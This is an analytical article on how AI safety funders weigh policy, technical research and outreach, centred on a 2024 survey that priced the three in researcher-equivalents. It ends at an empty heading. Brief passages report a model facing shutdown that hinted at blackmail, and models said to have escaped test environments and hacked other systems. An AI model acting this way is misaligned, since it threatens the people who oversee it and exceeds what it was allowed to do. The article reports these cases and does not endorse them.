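# Policy work, technical alignment research and public outreach: how AI safety researchers and funders rank them

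## The three kinds of work and how they can be compared

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including human extinction. Most people in the field and most of its donors support one of three kinds of work. Policy work aims to change what governments do about AI. Technical alignment research, or "technical research" for short, aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to test whether they do. Public outreach informs or persuades the public through video, journalism, books or protest. Money and trained people are scarce, so researchers and funders have long argued about which kind of work should get more.

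### What each kind of work does

Policy work divides into research and advocacy. Policy research is the analysis and drafting used to work out which rules or institutions would help. For example, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, examines how California should implement Senate Bill 53, its law on transparency in frontier AI (the most capable models). Policy advocacy is the lobbying, briefing and campaigning that gets policies adopted. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to the leaders of the US Senate, asking that the government set binding safety standards, that companies submit to independent evaluations, and that states stay free to pass stricter laws.

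Both halves should reduce risk in the same way, by getting a government to make companies do what they might otherwise skip, such as testing a model before release, or to slow development down. This fails if the law is weak, nobody enforces it, or the dangerous work moves to a country where the law does not apply.

Technical researchers work on the AI systems themselves. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) mentions an experiment at Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, in which a model facing shutdown hinted that it might use blackmail to prevent it. Experiments like this give developers a chance to find and correct faults before a model does damage. Other researchers try to read a model's internal computations (interpretability) or to limit what a misbehaving model could do (control). If these methods work and developers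 use them, the systems become safer even where no law requires it.

A recent example of public outreach is donotaccept.ai, a campaign about the risk of extinction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that spent most of its history on technical research, launched it in November 2026 with a video intended for cinemas and outdoor advertising planned for New York. The hope is that informed voters will press politicians into passing rules. For this to work, viewers have to understand the message, believe it and care enough to act, and politicians have to respond with rules that address the danger. In *rcc's Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, rcc (2026) thought the campaign would fail at the first step, because neither the video nor the website defined superintelligence and the video gave no reason to think it would kill anyone. Another reader disagreed,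 arguing that plenty of people already distrust AI companies.

The three kinds of work depend on each other. In a review of the field commissioned by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Michael Dickens points out that technical research and policy research reduce risk only when governments and companies adopt the results. Policy also depends on technical research, because a law that requires safety tests does little if nobody knows how to run a good one.

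### Where the boundaries blur

Evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves, use the methods of technical research but often serve policy work. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills under consideration in the US Congress in December 2026, one of them still a discussion draft. Each would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up an evaluations regime and would let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues judge the strongest, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while the other two bills rely on independent verification organisations. All three require tests reliable enough to justify a ban, and technical researchers would have to develop those tests.

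Test results are also used to argue for legislation. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), an announcement from her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs defended the SAFE AI Act by pointing to models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. It is harder to establish how much evaluators have contributed to laws already passed. One commenter on *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a critical essay on LessWrong, replied that their work was often "quite instrumental" in getting regulations passed, but added "as far as I'm aware". Lawmakers are still learning what evaluators' work involves, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), even as California and dozens of countries seek mandatory audits.

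Organisations also do more than one kind of work. FAR.AI, a technical research body, signed the September letter to the Senate. The head of MIRI also signed it, two months before his institute's cinema campaign.

Election spending fits better under policy advocacy than public outreach. An election advertisement reaches the public, as a documentary does, but its sponsors want particular legislators elected. In the 2026 midterms, super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates) put $72.3 million into races with AI in mind. In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) attributes $44.4 million of that to groups concerned with AI safety or hostile to the industry on populist grounds, and $27.9 million to the pro-industry side. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #85* that Tomorrow Together, a committee that backs candidates who support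 regulation of AI and data centres, won all six races in which it spent. But they consider it unclear how strongly AI affected the congressional results, because more voters named other concerns, such as the cost of living.

Field-building, which means recruiting, training and connecting people who will work on AI safety, supplies people for all three kinds of work. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously, and that the money created a pipeline of people into AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. A newer programme, the Frame Fellowship, does the same for outreach. It supports experienced video creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of what they make in that time concerns AI's effects on society. A donor to such a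 programme is paying for outreach indirectly, so a survey that lists field-building separately will understate support for outreach.

### Three questions in one

The three kinds of work can be compared by total importance, marginal value or fit. Total importance is how much worse off the world would be if all the work of one kind, such as technical research or policy work, had never happened. Marginal value is the good that the next dollar or the next person would do. Fit matters to somebody choosing a job or deciding where to donate, because the best choice depends on what that person can do.

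The most important kind of work overall may not be the one that most needs additional resources, and people do not always notice which question they are answering. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer, founded the nonprofit Palisade Research to study how AI can evade human control. He later concluded that such research had become plentiful and that the field now lacked people to explain it to the public. He could still think the research more important overall. The February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, asked about resources "on the current margin". One respondent considered every issue on the list extremely important and so answered according to which seemed most neglected. A reader of the results suspected that other respondents had voted for more of everything.

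Effective altruists, who try to find the ways of doing good that achieve most per dollar or hour, have a standard method for estimating marginal value. As Effective Altruism Concepts' *Three factor framework for focus area selection* sets it out, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours asks about a problem's importance (how much better the world would be if somebody solved it), its tractability (how solvable it is) and its neglectedness, then multiplies the three. Neglectedness in ordinary use means how little money and effort a kind of work already receives relative to its importance. In the multiplication, importance has a factor of its own, so the neglectedness term counts only existing resources. With units attached, the product comes out as good done per extra dollar:

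(good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The last factor is large when a field is small, since an extra million dollars doubles a budget of one million but barely changes a budget of a billion.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each doubling of spending on technical research does 30 units of good, each doubling of spending on policy advocacy does 12, and donors have spent $200 million on research and $20 million on advocacy. Returns diminish because each doubling costs twice as much as the one before. Raising spending from *x* to *y* then does *k* × log₂(*y*/*x*) units of good, where *k* is 30 for research and 12 for advocacy.

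| | Technical research | Policy advocacy |
|---|---|---|
| Spending so far | $200 million | $20 million |
| Good done by each doubling | 30 units | 12 units |
| Good done so far, counting from the first $1 million | 229 units | 52 units |
| Good done by the next $1 million | 0.22 units | 0.84 units |

Research is more important than advocacy overall. It has done more than four times as much good, and doubling its budget does two and a half times as much good as doubling advocacy's. But the next million dollars does almost four times as much good in advocacy. If research funding stays at $200 million, additional money does more good in advocacy until advocacy's budget reaches $80 million, at which point it does equal good in either.

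A planner who could divide the whole $220 million afresh would give about $157 million to research and $63 million to advocacy. So in this example, a person can consistently believe that research should get most of the money and that every new dollar should go to advocacy. Personal fit can reverse the advice again. A scientist who is five times as good at research as at lobbying should stay in research, because that difference outweighs advocacy's fourfold advantage at the margin.

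The result depends on how returns change as more work is done. Some work achieves nothing until it reaches a certain size. For example, a lobbying team too small to follow a bill through its committees may have no effect, and in that case the field's small size is a reason against giving it the next dollar. EA Forum's *ITN framework* notes that the three-factor method suits problems with diminishing returns, and that the philosophers Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have proposed replacing neglectedness with "leverage", meaning the effect that existing work has on the cost-effectiveness of additional work. Their version also covers constant and increasing returns.

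The EA Forum essay *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* raises another objection, that neglectedness is a weak guide when other funders share one's values, are well informed and behave fairly rationally. In the imaginary world, such funders would already have moved to the split of $157 million and $63 million. Advocacy would still be the smaller field, but a new dollar would do no more good there than in research. To infer from a field's small budget that extra money would do more good there, one needs some reason why other donors have passed it over.

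Claims about which AI safety work is neglected rest on rough figures. Dickens reports a quick estimate that work to get safety measures adopted receives less than 10% of what research receives. He also cites a count of LinkedIn profiles by Jason Green-Lowe, who ran an advocacy organisation, which found three governance researchers for every governance advocate. Dickens says he did not seriously try to measure how much funding goes to research compared with policy and advocacy. He wrote before the 2026 midterms, in which groups favouring regulation spent tens of millions of dollars. That spending shows how quickly money can flow into a neglected area, although it does not pay for work such as briefing committees.

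### What people say and what funders do

The evidence on how the field ranks the three kinds of work comes mainly from surveys and grants. Surveys, such as one from 2024 that valued policy, research and outreach in a single unit, record stated priorities. Grants show revealed priorities, which are inferred from how people spend their money. Survey respondents spend nothing by answering, and they can recommend more advocacy without having to find a competent advocate to pay. Grants commit real money, but they also reflect which organisations applied, what the funder's staff know how to judge and what each kind of work costs.

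Grant totals and survey answers don't always measure the same thing either. Dickens says that philanthropic funders invest heavily in technical research and less in policy. If survey respondents ask for more policy work, that doesn't contradict him because, as in the invented example, one field can have the larger budget while another is the better use of the next dollar. Year-to-year changes in a funder's grants are a better guide than its totals to where it thinks the next dollar should go.

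US tax law also distorts the record of grants. Chung (2024), in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, explains that ordinary charities, which fall under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, may do only limited lobbying and no election campaigning, while organisations under section 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit and may campaign as long as that is not their main activity. Donors can deduct gifts to 501(c)(3) organisations from their taxable income, but not gifts to 501(c)(4) organisations. Aprill (2018), in *Examining the Landscape of 501(c)(4) Social Welfare Organizations*, describes this difference as the trade-off for the freedom to campaign.

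If a donor's tax deduction is worth 35 cents on the dollar, a $100 gift to a research charity costs the donor $65, while a $65 gift to a lobbying organisation, which brings no deduction, pays for only $65 of lobbying. The donor would have to think lobbying about one and a half times as valuable per dollar to prefer it. Advocacy might therefore stay underfunded even among donors who agree about its value, and a funder's small spending on lobbying is weak evidence that it has a low opinion of lobbying.

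## The 2024 survey that priced policy, research and outreach in one unit

In 2024 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, was making grants in AI safety and asked readers with relevant experience to value policy work, technical research and public outreach in a single unit. He reported their answers on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, in *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* (Alexander, 2024).

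Alexander recruited the respondents through *Open Thread 343*, one of his blog's weekly open discussion posts. He invited anyone experienced in or familiar with AI grantmaking, AI alignment or AI policy to spend about 15 minutes on the survey. Sixty-one people replied. He disqualified 11, mostly for failing an opening question that checked whether they understood the task, and kept 50.

The 50 respondents volunteered and all read the same blog, so they may not represent the field. Few can have been professional grantmakers. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world do that job, so even a dozen among the respondents would have been at least a fifth of the profession. Most respondents had probably never had to pay for the things they were valuing.

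Alexander sometimes funds such work as a temporary grantmaker for SFF, which takes on people from the AI safety community for a month or two to distribute millions of dollars. He says these grantmakers rely on common-sense judgements, such as that an organisation seems good and is short of money. A list of exchange rates would help a grantmaker who may have only weeks to choose between a think tank and a training programme.

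### Why the unit was a researcher

Alexander saw no good way to use dollars as the unit, though they were the obvious choice, because respondents managed very different sums. A fund with $50 million will run out of its best opportunities and spend its last dollars on weaker ones. Its staff would therefore value an extra dollar less than a donor with $5,000 would, since the donor can give all of it to the best opportunity available.

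He therefore asked respondents to compare everything with one more technical alignment researcher graduating from a programme like MATS, which trains new researchers under experienced mentors. He specified a graduate "at the center, not the margin", meaning a typical graduate rather than the last person admitted. Respondents would answer 2 if they thought creating one new AI journalist was worth as much as creating two such researchers, or 0.5 if they thought it was worth half as much as creating one.

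The answers can be converted into dollars because one item on the list was $1 million given to a smart grantmaker who shared the respondent's values. The median respondent valued that at eight researchers, or $125,000 per researcher. Alexander rounded this to $100,000 and used it to add a second, experimental set of columns in dollars. He warned that individual estimates varied widely and that there were reasons to distrust the median.

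The conversion gives what respondents would pay for a researcher, which can differ a lot from what training one costs. The same is true of the other goods on the list, so judging whether one is worth buying requires knowing its price as well as the value respondents gave it.

### The medians

The values below are reconstructed from exchange rates that EA Forum commenters calculated from Alexander's published medians, and rounding may have shifted some values slightly.

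One commenter observed that respondents valued a technical AI academic as much as five typical researchers. Another observed that they valued a 5-point improvement in US AI policy as much as 13 academics, which makes it worth 65 typical researchers. The commenters also equated the improvement with 32.5 good video explainers (people who explain AI risk in videos), 93 typical policy people, or four and a third extraordinary policy people. Dividing 65 by each number gives a value of 2 typical researchers for a good explainer, 0.7 for a typical policy person and 15 for an extraordinary one.

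Two other exchange rates confirm the result. The commenters valued the policy improvement at $8.1 million, which is again about 65 times $125,000. They also valued a journalist at 1.2 typical researchers or 1.7 typical policy people, which again makes a typical policy person worth about 0.7 typical researchers.

| Good | Value in researchers | Value at $125,000 per researcher | Derivation |
|---|---|---|---|
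| US AI policy improved by 5 points | 65 | $8.1 million | 13 academics |
| A big company's safety orientation improved by 5 points | 20 | $2.5 million | 65 ÷ 3.25 |
| Extraordinary policy person | 15 | $1.9 million | 65 ÷ 4⅓ |
| $1 million for a good grantmaker | 8 | $1 million | $1 million ÷ $125,000 |
| Technical AI academic | 5 | $625,000 | 5 typical researchers |
| Good video explainer | 2 | $250,000 | 65 ÷ 32.5 |
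| AI journalist | 1.2 | $150,000 | 1.2 typical researchers |
| Typical technical researcher | 1 | $125,000 | the unit |
| Mass protests | 0.8 | $100,000 | 65 × 0.06 ÷ 5 |
| Typical policy person | 0.7 | $87,000 | 65 ÷ 93 |

With Alexander's rounder figure of $100,000 per researcher, every dollar value falls by a fifth, and the policy improvement is worth $6.5 million.

The order of the three kinds of work depends on which rows one compares. Among ordinary recruits, outreach comes first, technical research second and policy last. But an extraordinary policy person is worth three technical academics, and the 5-point improvement in policy is worth more than anything else in the table. So the respondents must have thought policy was important, but they seem to have thought that a typical new policy worker would do little to change it.

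### What the medians imply

If 93 typical policy people are worth as much as a 5-point improvement, each is worth about 0.05 points. An extraordinary one is worth about 1.15 points, more than twenty times as much. On these figures, an organisation does about as much good by finding one extraordinary policy person as by training twenty typical ones.

By this calculation, mass protests are worth 0.06 points, about the same as one typical policy person. Equaling the 5-point improvement would take more than 80 times whatever protests respondents had in mind. The calculation assumes that protests are useful only through US policy and that the value of a policy improvement is proportional to its size. If protests also affect companies or public opinion, the responses imply an even smaller effect on policy.

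Research on other movements doesn't settle whether the respondents' figure is too low. In *Do Protests Work?*, Dickens (2025) reviewed the highest-quality studies of protest outcomes and gave 90% odds that protests work in certain contexts, but thought it unclear how well the results generalise. Someone could accept both this evidence and the respondents' figure, because a protest can have a real effect and still move national policy by only a few hundredths of a point.

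The commenter who worked out the protest figure also listed several other implications:

- US policy matters 3.25 times as much as the internal policies of one big company.
- An academic is worth five typical researchers.
- An extraordinary technical researcher is worth one and two-thirds times as much as an entire new organisation.

This commenter thought a couple of the implications on the full list sounded "super wrong" but declined to say which. The list included the figures for policy people and protests.

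At 20 researchers per company, improving four big companies by 5 points each would be worth 80 researchers, which is oddly more than the same improvement in the policy of a government that can regulate all four. The two valuations are compatible if better public policy would change company behaviour only a little, but they are harder to reconcile if one expects binding rules to be the main way of making companies safer.

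Another commenter noted that journalists ranked above both technical researchers and policy people, and suggested that journalists might be so scarce that their marginal value had not started to fall. This is the neglectedness argument, but here it is a guess, since nobody in the discussion had counted the journalists.

A third commenter was surprised that respondents rated an AI think tank at the United Nations so low and a US one so highly. As far as this commenter knew, the UN think tank would be the first of its kind and probably a precondition for international coordination, while many US think tanks already worked on AI. Another replied that the AI group at RAND, a large US think tank, seemed small compared with the rest of RAND. The third commenter agreed but said that the group was expanding and that many others in and around government worked on AI safety and national security. The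 respondents may have doubted that a UN body could influence the countries where companies develop AI, which would justify their ranking even if the UN was the more neglected place to work.

All of these implications come from dividing one median by another, which can give a result that differs from what any respondent believes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three people answer as follows.

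| Respondent | Policy improvement | Video explainer | Explainers worth one improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| B | 65 | 1 | 65 |
| C | 200 | 2 | 100 |
| Median | 65 | 2 | 65 |

The medians are 65 and 2, as in the survey, and dividing them gives 32.5 explainers. But nobody in the example would accept that exchange, and the middle respondent would ask for twice as many. Finding out how many explainers Alexander's respondents thought a policy improvement was worth would require calculating each person's ratio and then taking the median.

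### How well the answers hold together

Alexander tried splitting the responses by whether people had policy or technical experience, and giving more weight to respondents who had more experience or whom he respected or trusted more. He didn't think either made an interesting difference to the answers. The first result is some evidence against the idea that technical and policy people each inflate the value of their own kind of work out of self-interest. But splitting a sample of 50 leaves two small groups, and when individual estimates vary widely, only a large difference between the groups would stand out.

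David Moss, a reader who analysed the answers, noticed that the earliest responses had many blanks for two items, the improvement in a big company's safety orientation and the option to "Fund Edith for one year". In a reply that appears in *All of Scott Alexander's Comments + Replies*, Alexander explained that the early respondents had never seen those items because he added them partway through, after thinking more about the questions.

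The median for companies therefore comes from fewer people than the median for US policy. If the people who answered early differed from those who answered late, that difference may explain some of the 3.25-to-1 ratio between the two medians. Recalculating the policy median using only people who answered both questions would remove the problem.

Moss excluded the two items and examined how the remaining answers correlated. He found three clusters: policy and think tanks, outreach, and technical work. Respondents who valued one good in a cluster highly tended to value the others in it highly too. The details varied with the method of analysis, but the broad pattern appeared under several methods. Moss found this reassuring about whether the answers were meaningful, but he didn't take it as evidence that the values were right.

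The clusters probably reflect different views about which kind of work reduces risk, since the choice of unit alone is unlikely to produce them. A respondent with a low opinion of training-programme graduates would give high numbers to everything else, and one with a high opinion would give low numbers. This would move all the answers up or down together rather than separate them into three groups.

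If so, the medians combine several schools of thought, and a funder who belongs to one of them has little reason to adopt those medians. But Alexander's split by experience made little difference, so the schools may not closely match people's jobs. Both the technical and policy groups probably included some people who favoured the other kind of work.

Alexander recommended using the results only as "a very rough starting point". Many respondents had told him that the questions were ambiguous, that they had to make extra assumptions, or that they were very unsure of their answers.

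### Whom the respondents were comparing

One commenter objected that the people on the list differed too much in seniority. Most technical researchers have some research or work experience, usually about five years in total. By comparison, the commenter thought, one of the two policy categories was massively underqualified and the other massively overqualified. The list had no category for someone who had worked in government long enough to know how it operates but had no special connections.

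The commenter would value such an official at more than ten of the typical policy people on the list, whom they valued at less than half the median. Half the median is 0.35 of a researcher, so the official would be worth roughly 3.5 researchers. The commenter would therefore rank experienced policy staff well above typical technical researchers, and inexperienced staff far below them. Policy work may rank low in the table only because respondents were thinking of junior staff.

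The outreach figures have a similar weakness. Commenters called the explainers "good video explainers", while respondents compared them with a *typical* researcher. Even if a good explainer is worth two typical researchers, an average explainer may be worth less than one.

The top categories are too broad to value with confidence. The same commenter found the "exceptional technical researcher" category very hard to assess because the people in it differ so much in impact. The best of them, such as the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, might achieve ten thousand times as much as the least effective. Two respondents could agree about everyone in the field and still give very different answers because they pictured different people.

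Readers were also unsure how long each person would work. Some items were for one year, and one reader asked whether the others meant a whole career, lasting until AI transformed or destroyed the world. The same reader asked whether "technical AI academic" meant only professors or also postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students. Another assumed the technical researchers were valued per year of work but was unsure whether the academics were too. The five-to-one ratio between academics and researchers has no clear meaning if some respondents pictured a professor's whole career and others one year of a doctoral student's work.

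### The price of a training place

A commenter involved in running MATS pointed out that $100,000 was four or five times the cost of adding one person to a cohort. At about $20,000 to $25,000 per extra place, $1 million could pay for 40 to 50 more people. The median respondent valued that sum at only eight researchers.

For those figures to be consistent, an extra trainee would have to be worth at most a fifth as much as a typical one. Another commenter argued that the extra trainee would be worse, because if MATS admits its best applicants first, the last person admitted is the weakest, while the respondents were valuing a typical graduate. Most participants had also spent dozens or hundreds of hours reading, or had taken part in community institutions that somebody had paid for, and the price of a place doesn't include any of this.

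The MATS commenter agreed that the last person admitted would be worse, all else being equal, but thought the effect was too small to overturn the estimate. MATS doesn't rank applicants on one list, because mentors choose trainees by their own criteria and seldom compete for the same people. An extra place often lets the programme support another mentor, who may look for different qualities. Staff had also found it hard to predict which trainees would do well. According to mentors, the sixth cohort was larger and more skilled than any before it.

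The critic replied that a programme can always raise its average by turning away its weakest trainees. Someone else suggested that the best applicants might come only if there were enough people to work with. The critic thought that quality mattered more than numbers and that growth would probably put off the strongest people, but accepted that a larger programme might help specialists find collaborators.

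Neither side showed that an extra trainee was worth as little as a fifth of a typical one. The MATS commenter's point about prediction makes so large a gap less likely, because people who can't predict which applicants will succeed can't reliably rank the weakest last. The other costs could explain more of the difference. If preparing someone for the programme costs $100,000 in other people's time and money, the apparent bargain disappears. Readers didn't know whether "creating" a researcher included that preparation, and the MATS commenter hoped it didn't.

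The money might also be hard to spend. Alexander later quoted a recruitment post warning that when grantmakers are short of time, millions of dollars can sit in an account for another year. Respondents who expected such delays would have valued the $1 million less. But Alexander was unconvinced, and named MATS as one of five organisations that could absorb another $10 million, though he described the list as "not really thought through".

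How policy work compares with research depends partly on what a training place costs. By the survey's median answers, one point of policy improvement is worth 13 researchers, if value rises in proportion to the improvement. A million dollars given to a grantmaker is worth eight researchers, so an advocacy group that receives the money instead has to improve policy by about 0.6 points to do equally well. If the grantmaker spends the million on places at MATS, and each extra trainee is worth half a typical one, the money produces as much value as 20 to 25 researchers. The advocacy group then has to improve policy by 1.5 to 1.9 points, roughly three times as much, even though the respondents' values are the same in both calculations.

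### Whether respondents valued policy too low

One commenter, who admitted to being biased, found the results "extremely implausibly bearish on public policy". The commenter pointed out that the US government can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies and many of their hardware suppliers, and has a $6 trillion budget and the world's most powerful military. The commenter thought it absurd to be almost indifferent between improving that government's AI policy by 5% and having 13 more academics or another $8.1 million for a grantmaker, and believed the respondents had greatly overrated the alignment community.

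Alexander mostly agreed. The best counterargument he could think of was that the leading AI think tanks were asking for grants of $2 million to $5 million and seemed to have a good deal of influence, so a grantmaker with $8 million might be able to improve policy by 5%. In that case, it would be right to value the money and the improvement equally.

This works because $8.1 million is worth at least as much as a 5-point improvement in US government policy if the money can buy that improvement, however important the government is. But it depends on the think tanks being as influential as Alexander supposed. Another reader, Nick Laing, asked him how they were influential and got no answer.

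Respondents were comparing the benefits of two things they would simply receive, so the cost of changing policy can't explain why they valued the policy improvement the same as 13 academics. Defending that answer requires believing that 13 academics would reduce the danger from AI as much as the better policy would. Alexander said he wasn't sure how his argument fitted with the questions that compared technical and policy work.

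Alexander's check on respondents' backgrounds also bears on the objection. If the respondents undervalued government because most of them worked on alignment, those with policy experience should have given noticeably higher figures for policy, but Alexander reported no difference large enough to interest him. The respondents could still have shared a bias, since they all read the same blog and many may have learned about AI risk from similar sources.

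Another commenter would instead have chosen the 32.5 video explainers over the policy improvement. They thought the US government's competence on extinction risk from AI was so close to zero that the explainers would probably raise it by more than 5%, but they considered "5%" badly defined and expected any clarification to change the estimate drastically. After reading Alexander's definition of the improvement, they still leaned towards the explainers, but admitted they hadn't thought about it much.

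## What counts as improving policy

Respondents to the 2024 survey valued a 5-point improvement in US AI policy as highly as 65 typical researchers, but readers who saw the figure disagreed about what that improvement meant. In a definition that later appeared in the discussion under *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, Alexander asked respondents to picture all the AI policies the United States might end up with, ranked by their own idea of a good outcome. That range starts out centred on the 50th percentile, and the improvement moves the centre to the 55th without changing the variance.

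A percentile gives a policy's rank, so the definition doesn't specify how much better the 55th percentile is than the 50th. The reader who had called "5%" badly defined still preferred the video explainers because they didn't see "a huge amount of variance within those percentiles". The answer is consistent because if all the likely policies are about equally good or bad, moving up the ranking gains very little.

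### From ranks to risk

Turning ranks into amounts requires an assumption about the shape of the range. The usual choice is the normal distribution, or bell curve, with its spread measured in standard deviations. A policy one standard deviation above the centre is better than about 84% of the possibilities. The 55th percentile is much closer to the centre:

Φ⁻¹(0.55) − Φ⁻¹(0.50) = 0.126 standard deviations

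Φ⁻¹ converts a percentile into a number of standard deviations from the mean. If policy that is one standard deviation better lowers existential risk by *S* percentage points, the improvement lowers it by 0.126 × *S* percentage points.

Suppose *S* is 5, so that moving from middling policy to the 84th percentile would cut the risk from, say, 20% to 15%. The 5-point improvement in policy then removes about 0.63 percentage points of risk. If 65 researchers are worth the same, each removes about 0.01 percentage points, or one chance in ten thousand.

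*S* depends on how much the possible policies differ and on how much policy affects the danger. The reader who preferred explainers had a low *S* because they thought the policies differed little. Someone who expects companies to evade any rule would also have a low *S*, while someone who thinks only governments can stop a reckless developer would have a high one. Two people can therefore agree about the value of researchers but give very different answers about policy.

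The value of a percentile point also depends on the starting point. Moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile is worth almost exactly twice as much as moving from the 50th to the 55th, so treating value as proportional to points is safe near the centre. But moving from the 90th to the 95th is worth 0.36 standard deviations, nearly three times as much as the step in the survey.

The bell curve may also overstate the improvement. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found that very small policy changes were overwhelmingly common, moderate ones fairly uncommon and very large ones surprisingly common, according to the reviewer in the discussion under *Informational lobbying theory and effectiveness*, an EA Forum review of research on lobbying Congress. If possible AI policies follow a similar pattern, most of them lie close together near the centre. In a Laplace distribution,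 which has a sharper peak and fatter tails than a bell curve, the 55th percentile is only 0.075 standard deviations above the centre. The improvement would then remove 0.37 points of risk instead of 0.63.

### Whether a researcher could be worth that much

If the catastrophe is human extinction, a typical researcher who reduces the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point saves about 800,000 lives in expectation. At that rate, two thousand more researchers would eliminate a 20% risk, so returns must diminish at some point, though they might not for the next few dozen people.

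The cost of training makes the figure harder to believe. An extra place at MATS costs $20,000 to $25,000, so if the figure were right, a donor could remove a percentage point of existential risk for $2 million to $2.5 million. Even if an extra trainee were worth only half as much as a typical one, $10 million would remove at least two points.

Anyone who finds this implausibly good has to change one of the assumptions. If they assume that a typical researcher removes 0.001 points, a tenth as much, but still think *S* is 5, then the policy improvement is worth about 630 researchers, nearly ten times the survey's median. In that case, the commenter who found the respondents too pessimistic about policy would be right.

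If the respondents keep the exchange rate of 65 researchers instead, *S* falls to about 0.5. Raising US policy from the middle of the range to the 84th percentile would then lower existential risk by only half a point. That is reasonable for somebody who thinks no likely US policy would affect the danger much, but it is hard to reconcile with the belief that binding rules could stop companies from building a dangerous system. To keep that rate, the respondents must therefore have either a very high opinion of typical researchers or a low opinion of what better policy can do.

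### If only very good policy helps

The calculation so far assumes that every step up the ranking does some good. Some people think that most possible policies are too weak to reduce the danger and that only an exceptionally good one would. They would value the improvement by how much more likely it makes such a policy.

| Outcome, by the original ranking | Original chance | After the 5-point improvement | With a spread 10% wider and the same centre |
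|---|---|---|---|
| Best tenth | 10% | 12.4% | 12.2% |
| Best hundredth | 1% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| Worst tenth | 10% | 8.0% | 12.2% |
| Worst hundredth | 1% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

If a policy in the best tenth would remove 20 points of risk and any other policy would remove none, the improvement lowers expected risk by 0.48 points. If only the best hundredth of policies would remove those 20 points, it lowers expected risk by 0.08 points, about a sixth as much. The improvement raises the chance of a top-hundredth policy by almost 40%, but that chance was very small to begin with. Policy work therefore falls relative to both research and outreach for people who think that only drastic measures would work, unless policy advocates can aim at those measures directly.

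An organisation that campaigns for drastic measures could make excellent policies more likely, but also terrible ones, for example by provoking a backlash. As the last column shows, widening the spread by 10% raises the chance of a policy in the top 1% more than the 5-point improvement does. But it raises the chance of a policy in the bottom 1% just as much, so it is worth doing only if the best policies would help more than the worst would harm. Alexander's definition excludes this kind of work because it holds the variance fixed.

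### Other meanings of better policy

A respondent could also have taken "improving policy" to mean a relative gain in the government's competence, the passage of a law, readiness for a crisis, or an international agreement. At the survey's median exchange rate, a one-standard-deviation improvement in policy is worth about 520 typical researchers. The table applies that rate to invented examples.

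| Meaning | Example | Standard deviations | Value in researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile shift | Centre moves from 50th to 55th percentile | 0.126 | 65 |
| Relative gain in competence | 5% gain for a government with a twentieth of full competence, where full competence is worth 4 standard deviations | 0.01 | 5 |
| Passage of a named law | Congress passes a law worth 1 standard deviation that would otherwise have failed | 1 | 520 |
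| Better odds for that law | Its chance of passing rises by 5 points | 0.05 | 26 |
| Readiness for a crisis | 30% chance of a crisis in which preparation improves the response by 0.5 standard deviations | 0.15 | 78 |
| International agreement | A treaty worth 3 standard deviations becomes 1 point likelier | 0.03 | 16 |

**Government competence.** The critic first read the question as being about a 5% improvement in the government's current competence. On this reading, policy ranks lower relative to both research and outreach, because the government has so little competence now that a 5% gain would be almost nothing. Policy falls furthest relative to outreach if a few good videos could teach officials the basics. However, so small a gain should also be cheap to achieve, so policy work could still be a good use of money.

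**A named law.** Policy work ranks far above research and outreach if the law is good and certain to pass. But advocates can usually only raise a law's chance of passing, and for the law in the table they would have to raise it by almost 13 percentage points to match the percentile shift. Few bills start with a good chance of passing. Lobbyists named several thousand bills in their disclosures for 2018, and 99% of those never came to a floor vote, according to *Informational lobbying theory and effectiveness*. In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the fate of 99 bills from several jurisdictions, of which 38 had passed. Predictions based only on whether a bill was before the US Congress were better than those a language model made from the bill's text, so an advocate's choice of legislature may matter as much as the drafting.

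If improving policy means preparing for a crisis, policy work ranks higher relative to technical research, because politicians who decide to act within weeks will probably use measures that somebody has already drafted. Policy research gains more than advocacy because the crisis itself creates much of the pressure to act. Outreach may also gain if voters who already understand the danger demand a serious response. These gains depend on a crisis that is alarming enough to prompt action but leaves time for it.

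**Company policy.** If the aim is for AI companies to behave more safely, work on government policy becomes less valuable relative to technical research, because a company can adopt a new safety method without waiting for a law. Policy work can still help through laws or the threat of them. It probably also becomes less valuable relative to outreach, since companies care about customers and recruits too, but the change is smaller if companies respond mainly to legal risk.

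**International agreement.** Policy becomes more important than research or outreach for anyone who expects a national law to drive dangerous work abroad, but additional policy work isn't necessarily more valuable. In the example, advocates would have to make the treaty more than four percentage points more likely to match the percentile shift. Below that, policy falls relative to both research and outreach. Technical research would regain some importance because governments would want ways to check that others were complying. So would outreach, if governments negotiate only when their voters insist.

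### Laws that safety advocates dispute

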